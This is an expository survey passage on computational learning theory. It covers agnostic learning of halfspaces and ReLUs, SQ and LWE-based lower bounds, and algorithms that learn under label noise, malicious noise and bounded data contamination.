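1. Compute all products of up to k coordinates of each input x, and use them to find the polynomial p of degree at most k that minimizes the average of |p(x) − y| over the training sample. This is a linear program.
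2. Find the threshold t between −1 and 1 for which the sign of p(x) − t makes the fewest mistakes on the sample, and output that classifier.

If t is picked uniformly at random between −1 and 1, the classifier errs on an example only when t falls between p(x) and y. That gap has length |p(x) − y| and the whole range has length 2, so the chance of an error is at most |p(x) − y|/2. The best t does at least as well as a random one does on average, so its training error is at most half the average absolute loss.

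Let c be the best halfspace. The difference |c(x) − y| is 2 where c is wrong and 0 elsewhere, so it averages 2·OPT. If some polynomial of degree k differs from c by at most 2ε on average, its loss is at most 2·OPT + 2ε. The fitted polynomial's loss is no larger, and halving this bound gives an error of at most OPT + ε, apart from sampling error.

Squared loss would be easier to minimize, but it gives wrong labels more influence. Flipping a label changes |p(x) − y| by at most 2, but changes (p(x) − y)² by 4|p(x)|, which can be very large. For inputs made of random bits, Kalai and colleagues could only guarantee an error of at most 8·OPT + ε with squared loss, which is no better than guessing once OPT reaches 1/16. They also note that a support vector machine with a polynomial kernel, a standard practical tool, can replace the first step, but it is no faster here because the proof needs about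 d^k examples.

### What degree the polynomial needs

A halfspace depends only on the number w·x and jumps from −1 to +1 at its threshold. The required degree is therefore the degree at which a polynomial in one variable can approximate this jump, on average over a Gaussian. Kalai and colleagues proved that the squared error of the best degree-k approximation falls like 1/√k. A squared error of at most ε² guarantees an absolute error of at most ε, so they needed k to be of order 1/ε⁴.

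Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026), in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*, explain that a direct construction from 2010 lowered the degree to order 1/ε², the best possible. They also give a short argument that comes within a logarithmic factor of that degree. They first smooth the halfspace by replacing c(x) with the average of c(ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·g) over fresh Gaussian noise g. This turns the jump into a ramp and changes the function by an average of order √(1 − ρ). As in the hidden-direction calculation, the noise multiplies the Hermite term of degree j by ρ^j, so dropping all terms above degree k adds an error of at most ρ^(k+1). To keep the smoothing error near ε, 1 − ρ has to be of order ε². The truncation error then falls below ε once k is of order log(1/ε)/ε².

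With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, about d/ε² = 100,000 samples contain enough information to find a halfspace within ε of the best. Polynomial regression takes d^O(1/ε²) steps, which is again about 10^300 if we ignore the constant in the exponent. Including the constant lowers this estimate, since a degree of about 20 is enough at ε = 0.1 for halfspaces through the origin. But a polynomial of degree 20 in 1,000 variables still has about 5 × 10^41 coefficients.

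A developer may prefer an actual halfspace, which takes less space to store and less time to evaluate than such a polynomial. Tikhonov and Vasilyan (2026), in *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, find one by first fitting a polynomial with the logistic loss, which grows no faster than absolute loss, and a penalty that discourages the polynomial from varying in many directions. They then search through halfspaces whose weight vectors are combinations of the few directions in which the fitted polynomial varies most. The total time is d^O(1/ε²) + (1/ε)^O(1/ε^2.5), so the dependence on d is the same as for polynomial regression. The best earlier method that outputs a halfspace, from 2021, took time d^O(1/ε⁴) plus a term that does not depend on d.

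### A first lower bound from noisy parities

Noisy parities gave the first evidence that Gaussian inputs do not make the problem fully easy. In the sparse parity problem, the inputs are lists of d random signs, and the label is the product of the signs at k secret positions. Noise then flips each label with some fixed probability. Trying every set of k positions takes time of order d^k, and the best algorithm known in 2014 took about d^(0.8k).

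Kalai and colleagues had already connected this problem to halfspaces for inputs made of random signs. The majority vote of the k secret signs is a halfspace, and the fraction of inputs on which it agrees with their product exceeds one half by about 1/√k. An agnostic halfspace learner with ε below this gap would therefore detect the parity.

*Embedding Hard Learning Problems into Gaussian Space* (Klivans and Kothari, 2014) turns the random signs into Gaussian inputs by multiplying each sign by the absolute value of a fresh Gaussian number, and leaves the labels unchanged. The product of the signs depends on whether the number of minus signs is odd or even, and the random magnitudes make that number hard to determine from a weighted sum. The halfspace's margin therefore drops from about 1/√k to exponentially small in k, so k can only be of order log(1/ε). If sparse parities take time d^Ω(k),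 agnostic learning of Gaussian halfspaces takes time d^Ω(log(1/ε)).

This lower bound rules out a running time polynomial in both d and 1/ε, but it is far from the upper bound. At ε = 0.1, log(1/ε) is 2.3 and 1/ε² is 100. Better analysis of the same instances cannot close the gap, because an algorithm can solve them in time d^O(log(1/ε)), as Diakonikolas and colleagues note.

### Matching bounds for statistical query algorithms

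In 2020 two groups independently proved that SQ algorithms need an exponent of d that is polynomial in 1/ε. One group, Goel, Gollakota and Klivans (2020), showed in *Statistical-Query Lower Bounds via Functional Gradients* that an SQ algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or about d^Ω(1/ε) samples. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021) raised this to d^Ω(1/ε²), which matches polynomial regression, in *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals*.

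Their proof constructs labels that agree with a halfspace fairly often but make its direction v hard to find. For example, let y be the sign of v·x when |v·x| is below 1.18, and the opposite sign otherwise. The halfspace sign(v·x) matches y on 76 percent of the examples, but the average of y times any polynomial in x of degree 2 or less is zero. The positive examples and the negative examples therefore each have the same means and covariances as a standard Gaussian, and an algorithm has to use third-order averages to find v.

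Adding more stripes of alternating labels also hides v from higher-order averages, but the halfspace then agrees with fewer labels. The table compares this agreement with the excess error of polynomial regression.

| Highest degree k at which averages reveal nothing | Values of v·x where the label changes | Agreement of sign(v·x) with the labels | Excess error that degree-k regression guarantees |
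|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, ±1.18 | 76% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0, ±0.93, ±1.96 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 20 | 21 values | about 60% | about 0.10 |

In each row, the agreement exceeds 50 percent by exactly the excess error in the last column. To see why, let c be a halfspace and let f be a labeling that is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree up to k. For any polynomial p of degree up to k, the average of f·c equals the average of f·(c − p), which is at most the average of |c − p|. The correlation between f and c is therefore at most the error of the best polynomial approximation to c. By linear programming duality, some f, possibly with randomized labels, reaches this limit.

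An agnostic learner whose excess error is smaller than the halfspace's advantage would predict these labels better than chance and so distinguish them from coin flips. An SQ algorithm needs either a query of tolerance d^(−Ω(k)) or 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries to do this, by the hidden-direction bound. Since k is of order 1/ε², this gives the bound of d^Ω(1/ε²), which holds for fixed ε and for ε as small as some power of 1/d.

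The argument also works for many other classes. If approximating a class requires polynomials of degree k, SQ algorithms need about d^k time to learn it agnostically, and polynomial regression achieves this. For Gaussian inputs, improving substantially on polynomial regression would therefore require an algorithm outside the SQ model.

### The reduction from Learning with Errors

In 2023, Diakonikolas and colleagues extended the lower bound to every kind of algorithm, under the same assumption about LWE as in the distribution-free case. Let c > 0 and α < 2 be constants. If ε ≤ 1/(log d)^(1/2+c), then agnostically learning halfspaces with Gaussian inputs to error OPT + ε takes time at least

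min{ d^Ω(1/(ε√log d)^α), 2^(d^0.99) }.

The second term matters only when ε is around 1/√d or smaller, where the first would exceed the cost of a brute-force search.

The proof starts from the continuous version of LWE that Tiegel used, here with a secret vector s and numbers taken modulo 2. The number that accompanies x is ⟨x, s⟩ plus a small error in one case and random in the other.

The reduction keeps x unchanged and replaces the number with a label that is +1 if the number is below 1 and −1 otherwise. In the first case, apart from the small errors, the label is +1 when the floor of ⟨x, s⟩ is even and −1 when it is odd. The secret thus divides space into parallel stripes with alternating labels, each 1/‖s‖ wide, or 0.1 if ‖s‖ = 10. In the second case, the label is a fair coin flip. If LWE is hard, no fast algorithm can tell the striped labels from coin flips.

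The striped labels still correlate slightly with a halfspace. Consider two halfspaces, one that predicts +1 where ⟨x, s⟩ is above 1/3 and one that predicts +1 where it is below 2/3. Outside the strip between 1/3 and 2/3, their predictions differ, so exactly one is right. Inside the strip both predict +1, which is almost always correct because the strip lies in the middle of a positive stripe. Their error rates therefore add up to 1 minus roughly the share of inputs in the strip. That share is of order 1/‖s‖, so at least one of the halfspaces has an error below 1/2 by an amount of this order. For ‖s‖ = 10, the strip contains 1.3 percent of the inputs, so one of the two has an error of at most about 49.3 percent. The halfspace sign(⟨x, s⟩) has a slightly lower error, 48 percent.

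A fast agnostic learner with ε set to a third of the halfspace's advantage would distinguish the two cases and so solve LWE. This ε is of order 1/‖s‖, so the length of s determines which values of ε the theorem covers. The usual continuous LWE problem has a secret of length √d, which would cover only ε of about 1/√d or less. To reach larger values, Diakonikolas and colleagues first convert LWE into a version whose secret has only k nonzero entries, and then into a continuous version in which ‖s‖ is of order √(k·log d). Distinguishing the two cases then takes time at least d^(k^β) for every β < 1. In terms of ε, k is of order 1/(ε²·log d), which gives the exponent in the theorem.

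At d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this exponent is about 14, ignoring constants, compared with 100 in the SQ bound. The theorem also doesn't cover a fixed ε as d grows, because the largest ε it allows shrinks with d. It does rule out any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

The description "near-optimal" is still fair when ε is much smaller than 1/log d, because the factor √log d then hardly affects the exponent. Huang and Juba (2026) proved in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* that no polynomial-time algorithm reaches an excess error of 1/(log d)^(1/2+c), even for halfspaces through the origin. The earlier proof did not cover these because it uses two parallel halfspaces, at least one of which must miss the origin. Huang and Juba instead calculated the advantage of sign(⟨x, s⟩) directly by writing the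 alternating labels as a Fourier series.

### Nearly half the labels are wrong in the hard cases

In the instances built from LWE, OPT is just below 1/2. If the best halfspace were the true rule, an attacker would have had to mislabel almost half the data. The sparse parity and SQ constructions also have OPT close to 1/2 when ε is small. These bounds therefore do not show that learning is hard for a developer who expects 5 percent of the labels to be wrong.

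With so few wrong labels, even a simple method works reasonably well. For a halfspace through the origin, the learner can average y·x over the sample and use the result as the weight vector. On clean data, the average points in the direction v of the true halfspace and has length 0.80. An attacker can pick a direction u perpendicular to v and flip the 5 percent of labels for which y·(u·x) is largest. The average then has components of 0.72 along v and −0.21 along u, which puts it 16 degrees away from v. Two halfspaces at an angle of 16 degrees disagree on 16/180 of Gaussian inputs, so the learned halfspace misclassifies 8.9 percent of clean inputs.

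Kalai and colleagues proved that a simple algorithm of this kind has error O(OPT·√log(1/OPT) + ε) and runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. The logarithm appears because, when OPT is small, the attacker can concentrate on flipping labels far in the tails, where each flip moves the average more. If the attacker can flip only one label in a million, the same attack produces an error of about four times OPT, compared with less than twice OPT in the 5 percent example.

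The known limits at small OPT apply to one common approach, which replaces the number of mistakes with a convex surrogate loss that is easier to minimize. Huang and Juba cite a 2020 result that this approach cannot improve on the factor √log(1/OPT), even with Gaussian inputs. Awasthi, Balcan and Long had already found a polynomial-time algorithm that does, with error C·OPT + ε for some constant C, and later work extended this guarantee to halfspaces with any threshold.

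Daniely (2015), in *A PTAS for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, brought the constant arbitrarily close to 1 with an algorithm that, for every fixed μ > 0, reaches error (1 + μ)·OPT + ε in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. He proved this for inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere, but it carries over to Gaussian inputs when the halfspace passes through the origin, because scaling an input to length 1 does not change which side it lies on. With OPT at 0.05, setting μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.005 gives a total error of at most 0.06. If OPT and ε are both ten times smaller, the same μ still works, whereas polynomial regression would need a degree 100 times higher for the same relative precision.

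This result also means no one can prove that, for halfspaces through the origin, a fixed approximation factor above 1 is impossible in polynomial time. But if LWE is hard, the exponent in Daniely's running time must grow as μ shrinks. Otherwise the learner could set μ = ε and get error at most OPT + 2ε in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, which the hardness of LWE rules out. The hard instances in that argument again have OPT near 1/2, so it does not show how quickly the exponent must grow when only a few labels are wrong.

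Constant-factor guarantees depend heavily on the Gaussian assumption. The algorithms rely on a Gaussian putting little probability close to any hyperplane, a property that fails for discrete data such as word counts. In 2021, Diakonikolas and colleagues knew of no polynomial-time algorithm with error O(OPT) + ε for any discrete distribution. The guarantee of OPT + ε takes longer to achieve but depends less on the Gaussian assumption. Kalai and colleagues proved it for random bits. They also proved it, in polynomial time for each fixed ε, for every log-concave distribution, a family that includes exponential distributions and uniform distributions on convex sets. Klivans and colleagues showed that for Gaussian inputs, a running time of about d^(1/ε²) is enough for this guarantee even under bounded contamination.

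Another way to relax the problem is to compare the learner with the best halfspace after a small random shift of size σ to the inputs. This gives less credit to halfspaces that fit the data only because of examples very close to their boundary. The known algorithms for this smoothed problem take time d^(Õ(1/σ²)·log(1/ε)) and work for a broad family of distributions with light tails. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Smoothed Agnostic Learning* (2026) gives SQ evidence that this running time is essentially the best possible. High accuracy therefore takes much less time, but the exponent still grows quickly as σ shrinks.

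### ReLUs

Polynomials approximate ReLUs more easily than they approximate halfspaces, because a ReLU has a kink instead of a jump. The squared error of the best polynomial of degree k falls like 1/k^1.5 for a ReLU, compared with 1/√k for a halfspace. Ordinary least squares is a natural choice because the learner's goal is a small squared error. To get a root-mean-square error within ε of the best ReLU's, least squares needs polynomials of degree on the order of 1/ε^(4/3), which is about 22 at ε = 0.1 if we ignore constants.

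With Gaussian inputs, the constants make a large difference. For a ReLU with zero threshold and a weight vector of length 1, the best quadratic polynomial has a root-mean-square error of 0.106. Fitting a quadratic in 1,000 variables means finding about 500,000 coefficients, which is demanding but possible. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes a degree of about 55, which is infeasible. The lower bounds describe how the difficulty grows as ε shrinks, so they don't rule out an easy fit at moderate accuracy.

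Goel and colleagues proved the first such bound for general SQ algorithms by showing that an agnostic learner for single ReLUs could be used to learn small networks. These networks have one hidden layer and pass a weighted sum of several ReLUs through an S-shaped function. The procedure keeps an estimate of the network and, in each round, computes the gradient of a convex loss, which indicates how the estimate should change at each input. It uses these changes as labels and runs the agnostic learner to find a function that correlates with them almost as well as the best single ReLU. It then mixes this function into the estimate. This is the Frank–Wolfe method again, applied to functions instead of vectors.

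Each round only requires the learner to handle labels that no single ReLU fits well, which an agnostic learner can do by definition. After enough rounds, the estimate is close to the whole network. But some networks of this type are hard for SQ algorithms to learn because the low-degree terms of their hidden units cancel. So no efficient SQ algorithm can agnostically learn single ReLUs. Specifically, for some constants b and c between 0 and 1/2, a learner using tolerance d^(−(1/ε)^b) needs at least 2^(d^c)·ε queries.

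The constant b was small. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues' 2021 paper, the best lower bound until then was d^Ω((1/ε)^(1/36)), and at ε = 0.1 the quantity (1/ε)^(1/36) is 1.07. Their duality method raised the bound to d^Ω(1/ε), where ε is again the root-mean-square error. For correlational SQ algorithms, which can query only averages of the label times a function of the input, they proved a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε^(4/3)). This matches least-squares polynomial regression, so any faster SQ method would have to use the labels differently. Smooth activation functions are much easier to fit. For a sigmoid, a polynomial of degree about log²(1/ε) is enough.

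The 2023 LWE reduction also works for ReLUs, with the same striped labels. A ReLU rises gradually, so its contributions from neighboring stripes cancel more completely than a halfspace's do, leaving a correlation r of order 1/‖s‖² instead of 1/‖s‖. Multiplying the ReLU by r gives a squared error of at most 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r². When the labels are random, no function can have a squared error below 1. The advantage the learner has to detect is therefore only of order 1/‖s‖⁴.

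This weakens the resulting theorem. Under the same assumption about LWE, for any constants c > 0 and α < 1/2, if ε ≤ 1/(log d)^(2+c), then reaching a squared error of OPT + ε takes time at least

min{ d^Ω(1/(ε·log² d)^α), 2^(d^0.99) }.

For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the expression in the first exponent is at most 1.4, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound at that size. For large d and small ε, it shows that the exponent must grow like a power of 1/ε. The fastest known algorithm with this guarantee, from 2020, runs in time d^poly(1/ε), which matches the lower bound up to the choice of power.

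As with halfspaces, even the best function is nearly useless in the hard cases. The best ReLU has a squared error just below 1, while always answering 0 gives an error of exactly 1. A guarantee such as 2·OPT + ε would be trivial on such data, so these cases don't rule out the known polynomial-time algorithms, which have weaker guarantees.

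## Is learning harder when the attacker can change inputs as well as labels?

Polynomial regression tolerates wrong labels because the inputs are still Gaussian. An attacker who can also change inputs can ruin it with a single example. In 1,000 dimensions, a forged input whose first coordinate is 32 and whose other coordinates are zero is about as long as a typical Gaussian input, but the 20th power of its first coordinate is about 10^30. A polynomial that fits all the clean data may have an enormous error at this point, so the regression instead returns one that fits the forged example but fits the clean data poorly.

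The known remedies remove suspicious inputs before fitting. How well any remedy can work depends on what else the attacker may do. Unlike malicious noise, bounded contamination lets the attacker see the entire sample first and choose which clean examples to delete. Choosing the deletions can matter a great deal to a fast learning algorithm, though seeing the sample first turns out to matter little.

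### What the attacker gains by seeing the sample

In the toy example, an algorithm accepts if the number of ones is a multiple of 100. An attacker who sees 10,000 coin flips can force acceptance by changing at most 50 of them. If the algorithm instead runs on 10,000 flips drawn at random from a million, the random draw alone makes the number of ones vary by about 50 in either direction, so the chance of acceptance stays very close to 1 percent, whatever the attacker did.

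An attacker who doesn't know which examples the algorithm will use can control only the overall composition of the large sample, and could have chosen that composition in advance. Blanc and Valiant use this idea to prove that the two kinds of attacker are equivalent. Blanc and colleagues also show that a malicious attacker gains no power from seeing the whole sample before acting.

### Deletion when the input distribution is unknown

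The attacker who commits in advance can still remove up to an η share of the clean distribution and replace it with forged examples. A distribution-free learner must succeed for every distribution, so it can treat what is left of the clean distribution as the true one. The attack then only adds an η share of forged examples, which is Huber contamination. A learner that tolerates malicious noise also tolerates Huber contamination.

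This argument gives the conversion from malicious noise to bounded contamination used earlier to get the 3η/2 error bound. Suppose the learner's error under malicious noise is 6 percent, and the attacker deletes 5 percent of all mail, including every invoice. The learner is wrong on at most 6 percent of the remaining mail and possibly on everything deleted, so its total error is at most 0.95 × 6 + 5 = 10.7 percent. So, if a fast algorithm learns a class distribution-free under malicious noise, another fast algorithm learns it under bounded contamination at the same rate η, with an error larger by about η.

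"Fast" here means polynomial, but the polynomial grows quickly. For a learner that needs 10,000 messages with 1,000 yes-or-no features, the conversion at ε = 0.1 requires several hundred batches of about 5 × 10^25 messages each, ignoring constants.

The batches make failure unlikely, which was unexpectedly difficult to achieve. On clean data, the usual method is to train several classifiers on separate parts of the sample and keep the one that does best on a held-out part. But an attacker who sees all the parts can coordinate the forgeries in the held-out part with those in the others, so the test no longer measures the true error. Blanc and colleagues prove that this method can fail under bounded contamination, and they replace it with one that works for any learner.

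The equivalence also extends older results about malicious noise to bounded contamination. For example, Kearns and Li showed how to turn any fast learner that uses m clean examples into one that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of order (log m)/m. The obvious tolerable rate is 1/m, since at much lower rates the sample probably contains no forged examples. For m = 10,000, their result raises the tolerable rate from 0.01 percent to about 0.09 percent, ignoring constants.

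### Deletion when the distribution is known

A learner designed for one distribution cannot make the same move, because what remains after the deletions is a different distribution. Blanc and colleagues show that the loss can be severe. If one-way functions exist, then for every constant r there is a class of functions on uniformly random bits, and a rate η, such that a fast algorithm learns the class to high accuracy under malicious noise at rate η, while no fast algorithm reaches even 51 percent accuracy under bounded contamination at rate η/r. (A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Almost all cryptography presupposes that such functions exist.)

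The construction hides a secret key in the labels. One-way functions make it possible to build pseudorandom functions, where a short key determines a function whose values no fast algorithm can tell from coin flips without the key. Each function in the class treats the inputs as two groups:

- On the "value side", the labels are the values of a pseudorandom function.
- On the "key side", the labels spell out a codeword from which the learner can compute the key. Many different inputs reveal the same bit of the codeword.

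A malicious attacker can add key-side examples that give the opposite value for a bit, but it cannot remove the examples that reveal the true value. When it does add them, the learner sees the conflict and marks the bit as unknown. The codewords come from an error-correcting code that allows list decoding, so even with a large share of the bits missing, a fast algorithm can find the short list of codewords that match the rest. The learner tries each one and keeps the codeword whose pseudorandom function best predicts the value side.

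Under bounded contamination, the attacker can change a bit without leaving a conflict by relabeling every example that reveals it. The codewords consist almost entirely of zeros, so the attacker can relabel every 1 as 0 by changing only a small part of the sample. The key side then contains only zeros, whatever the key was, and the value side looks like coin flips. The ratio r between the two tolerable noise rates is larger when the codewords contain fewer ones.

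A pseudorandom function needs a key that is close to uniformly random, but the code is restricted to words with few ones, which are not. The construction therefore passes the codeword through an extractor, a procedure that uses a short random seed to produce nearly uniform bits from an uneven source. The seed has only about log d bits, so the learner can try every possible seed.

Such a class would not come up in practice, but it shows that no general method can turn every fast learner for malicious noise into a fast learner for bounded contamination when the distribution is fixed, even if the new learner only has to tolerate a thousandth of the noise.

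### Learners that ignore contradictory examples

The malicious-noise learner in that construction relies on contradictory examples as evidence of tampering, but many ordinary algorithms make no use of them. Blanc and colleagues define a learner as ignoring contradictory examples if adding the pair (x, +1) and (x, −1) to its sample never changes its output. Correlational SQ algorithms have this property because the two examples contribute g(x) and −g(x) to an average of y·g(x), and these cancel.

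For these learners, the gap shrinks to a factor of two. Suppose an attacker with bounded contamination replaces an invoice with a forged advertisement. A malicious attacker can get the same effect with two forged examples instead of one, by adding a copy of the invoice with the opposite label, which cancels the original, and then adding the advertisement. A fast learner of this type that withstands 10 percent malicious noise can therefore be converted into one that withstands bounded contamination at any fixed rate below 5 percent, with almost the same error.

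The factor of two is unavoidable if one-way functions exist. The proof again hides a key, this time on a carefully chosen share of the inputs, such as 11.5 percent. With bounded contamination at 6 percent, the attacker can relabel half of these key-side examples so that they contradict the other half, and the learner gets no information about the key. A malicious attacker at 10 percent can forge 10 percent of the sample, but the clean key-side examples still outnumber the forgeries, at 0.9 × 11.5 = 10.35 percent. The learner guesses each bit of the key at random, favoring the value with more support, and the code corrects the wrong guesses. A majority vote on each bit would be unsafe, because the attacker could concentrate on some of the bits and outvote the clean examples there by one example per bit.

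It is still open whether there is any natural class of functions for which a learner gains by paying attention to contradictions.

### Filtering the inputs

For classes that people want to learn, such as halfspaces and combinations of them, algorithms that filter the data limit how hard learning under bounded contamination can be. In 2018 Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart gave such algorithms for geometric concepts with Gaussian inputs. One of them learns intersections of k halfspaces, which output +1 only if all k halfspaces do. For fixed k, its running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε, but Klivans and colleagues list its error as about k^(4/11)·η^(1/11) + ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. For k = 2 and η = 0.05, the first term is 0.98, while random guessing has an error of 0.5. Getting that term below 0.1 would require a contamination rate of less than one in a trillion.

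In May 2025, Klivans and colleagues reduced the error to 2η + ε for every class that low-degree polynomials approximate well in squared error. This error is the best possible for deterministic classifiers. They describe the result as surprising because researchers had widely believed that such polynomials protected only against wrong labels. The clean inputs must come from a known hypercontractive distribution, meaning that the high moments of a low-degree polynomial are not too large compared with its average size. Gaussians, log-concave distributions and random bits qualify. The learner also needs untouched, unlabeled inputs for comparison.

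The algorithm generalizes the spectral filter for means, which looks for a direction with too much variance. It considers all polynomials up to a certain degree whose average absolute value on clean inputs is close to zero, and finds the one with the largest total on the contaminated sample. This search is a convex program. If that total is small, the filter stops. Otherwise it finds a cutoff beyond which the sample contains at least twice as many points as expected from clean data, deletes those points, and starts again. Apart from a small initial loss, it never deletes more clean points than forged ones.

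After filtering, the algorithm runs ordinary polynomial regression. To see why this works, let p be a polynomial that approximates the true function c. Since c is +1 or −1, p(x)² is close to 1 for most clean inputs, so p(x)² − 1 has a small average absolute value on clean data. The filter therefore ensures that the total of p(x)² − 1 over the remaining sample is not large. Forged points where p is huge would make this total large, so few of them can survive the filter. The other forged points raise the regression's error by no more than the same number of wrong labels would.

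Suppose the filter has removed forged points that make up a fraction a of the sample. The remaining forged points, at most a fraction η − a, can cause about that many mistakes. The filter may also have removed an equal number of clean points, and the attacker deleted another fraction η. Counting all of these as errors gives (η − a) + a + η = 2η, plus ε for approximation and sampling.

When the attacker can change inputs as well as labels, the polynomial p needs a higher degree. Its squared error has to be of order ε⁴ to make p² − 1 small enough, whereas ε² is enough for label noise. By the same kind of analysis, the exponent of d for intersections of k halfspaces rises from about log(k)/ε⁴ for label noise to about log(k)/ε⁸.

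Klivans and colleagues also let the attacker add more examples than there are clean ones, but not delete any. Suppose the attacker adds 10,000 forged messages to 10,000 clean ones, and the best halfspace is wrong on 1,000 of the 20,000. All 1,000 mistakes might be on clean messages, so the guarantee is an error of 10 percent plus ε. This guarantee is meaningful only if some halfspace also fits most of the forged data. The filter must now delete much more sparingly, and the proof needs polynomials that bound the true function from above and below everywhere. No such polynomials of low degree exist for the class of monotone functions, whose output never drops from +1 to −1 when input bits switch from −1 to +1. Under bounded contamination, learning monotone functions to constant accuracy takes time of about 2^√d, ignoring logarithms in the exponent, but when half the data are forged, it takes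 exponentially many examples in d, however much computing time is available.

### Halfspaces on random bits

The filter's running time has 1/ε in the exponent, so it is not polynomial in both d and 1/ε. As under label noise, earlier halfspace algorithms that are polynomial in both rely on few inputs lying close to the boundary. This condition can fail badly when the inputs are random bits. For example, if a halfspace gives equal weight to two bits and ignores the rest, the weighted sum is exactly zero on half of all inputs.

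Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, gave the first algorithm for uniformly random bits that runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. It rests on the fact that a halfspace on bits either depends almost entirely on a few of them, or has a few heavy weights and many small ones of comparable size. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

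1. It finds the influential bits by averaging y·x_i over the sample for each bit i. These products are always +1 or −1, so a small share of forged examples cannot shift their average far.
2. It learns the heavy weights. They are so few that a very small sample is enough, and at low contamination rates such a sample probably contains no forged examples.
3. It learns the small weights by minimizing a convex loss after removing outliers. A sum of many small random terms is nearly Gaussian, so few inputs lie close to the boundary after all.

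It also runs a linear program for the case where only a few bits matter, and keeps whichever classifier makes the fewest mistakes on fresh data.

Under label noise, the error is O(OPT^(1/25)) + ε. With OPT at 0.05, OPT^(1/25) is 0.89, so the guarantee is useless at that noise rate. OPT would have to be 10^−25 for this term to fall to 0.1. Chandrasekaran and colleagues think the exponent can probably be improved. For bounded contamination, they state the error as η^O(1) + ε, where η is also raised to some fixed power. The result removes 1/ε from the exponent of the running time, but a developer who expects a few percent of forged data would still need the slower methods.

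### Reaching error η + ε

Klivans and colleagues reached the optimal error η + ε with an ERM oracle in a September 2026 paper, where they also remove the oracle for classes with low-degree approximators. The game between learner and opponent is the same, except that the opponent plays a polynomial q in each round instead of a mixture of functions from the class. The learner replies with the sign of q, and the opponent updates q's coefficients with a gradient step, which doesn't require searching the class.

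Filtering only once at the start would not give the sharper error bound, so the algorithm filters again in every round, with weights that depend on the current polynomial. Across all rounds, it still removes no more clean points than forged ones, apart from the small initial loss. Klivans and colleagues had the idea for this reweighted filter, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra completed the proof.

The table gives some of the running times, where Õ hides logarithmic factors.

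| Functions to learn | Clean inputs | Time to reach error η + ε |
|---|---|---|
| One halfspace | Gaussian or random bits | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian or random bits | d^Õ(log(k)/ε²) |
| Any function of k halfspaces | Gaussian or random bits | d^Õ(k²/ε²) |
| Any function of k halfspaces | Log-concave with Gaussian-like tails | d^Õ(k⁵/ε⁶) |
| Signs of polynomials of degree q | Gaussian | d^Õ(q²/ε²) |
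| Decision trees of size s | Random bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Monotone functions | Random bits | d^Õ(√d/ε) |

For one halfspace, this running time matches that of polynomial regression under label noise, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Ignoring those factors, the learner needs no extra time when the attacker can also forge and delete inputs. For intersections of halfspaces, the exponent has fallen from log(k)/ε⁸ to log(k)/ε² in sixteen months.

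Most of these running times are impractical. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula for monotone functions gives about 10^950, while there are only about 10^301 possible inputs. Decision trees have the shortest running time, with an exponent of about 7 for s = 100 if we ignore constants and use natural logarithms.

### From label noise to full contamination

More generally, the 2026 paper concludes that if the inputs are Gaussian or uniformly random bits, any reasonable class that an efficient SQ algorithm can learn under adversarial label noise is also efficiently learnable under bounded contamination.

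The argument starts from the SQ lower bound of about d^ℓ for agnostic learning, where ℓ is the degree polynomials need to approximate the class in average absolute error. This bound holds for both random bits and Gaussian inputs, so an efficient SQ learner can exist only if ℓ is small. A small ℓ is not immediately enough for the filter, because a polynomial p can have small average absolute error and still be so large on rare inputs that p² − 1 is not small on average.

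Klivans and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing p with its sign. If the average absolute error of p is at most ε/8, then sign(p) disagrees with the true function on at most an ε/8 share of inputs, and the learner can treat these disagreements as extra contamination. The sign of a degree-ℓ polynomial can be approximated well in squared error by a polynomial of degree about ℓ²/ε⁴. A 2011 theorem establishes this for Gaussian inputs. For random bits, it follows from OpenAI's 2026 resolution of the Gotsman–Linial conjecture, which concerns how sensitive such functions are to changes in single bits.

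The exponent of d thus grows from ℓ to about ℓ²/ε⁴. For fixed ε, a polynomial running time stays polynomial, but its exponent can grow enormously. For halfspaces, ℓ is about 1/ε², so at ε = 0.1 the exponent would go from 100 to 100 million, ignoring constants. Smoothing the halfspaces first, as in the earlier degree bound, avoids this increase in the table because it gives a polynomial whose square also stays close to 1 on average.

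In 2025 Klivans and colleagues cautioned that many lower bounds for label noise do not apply directly to bounded contamination, even though the attacker there is stronger. The two settings measure error differently. An agnostic learner has to predict the corrupted labels, and the reductions use those predictions to detect hidden structure. Under bounded contamination, the learner has to match the true function instead, and it may predict the corrupted labels no better than chance.

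The hidden-key construction also uses uniformly random bits, but it does not contradict the conclusion about SQ learners. Its attack changes the 1 labels on the key side to 0 without changing any inputs or even needing to see the sample, so an attacker limited to label noise can carry it out. Therefore, if one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm can learn the class agnostically, and the 2026 result does not apply to it. A malicious attacker cannot carry out this attack because it cannot choose which examples to relabel.

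## How much do the hardness results depend on assumptions that could fail?

The proof that bounded contamination can be much harder than malicious noise assumes that one-way functions exist. Every other lower bound that covers all fast algorithms also needs an unproven assumption, and some of these assumptions are safer than others. One of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), turned out to be false in October 2026. It stated that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, takes exponential time.

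| Model or assumption | Lower bounds that use it | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SQ model, no assumption | Means, covariances, halfspaces, ReLUs | Proved, but only for SQ algorithms |
| P ≠ NP | Halfspaces and ReLUs, if the learner must output a function of the same kind | Open, widely believed |
| One-way functions exist | Gap between malicious noise and bounded contamination | Open; almost all cryptography presupposes it |
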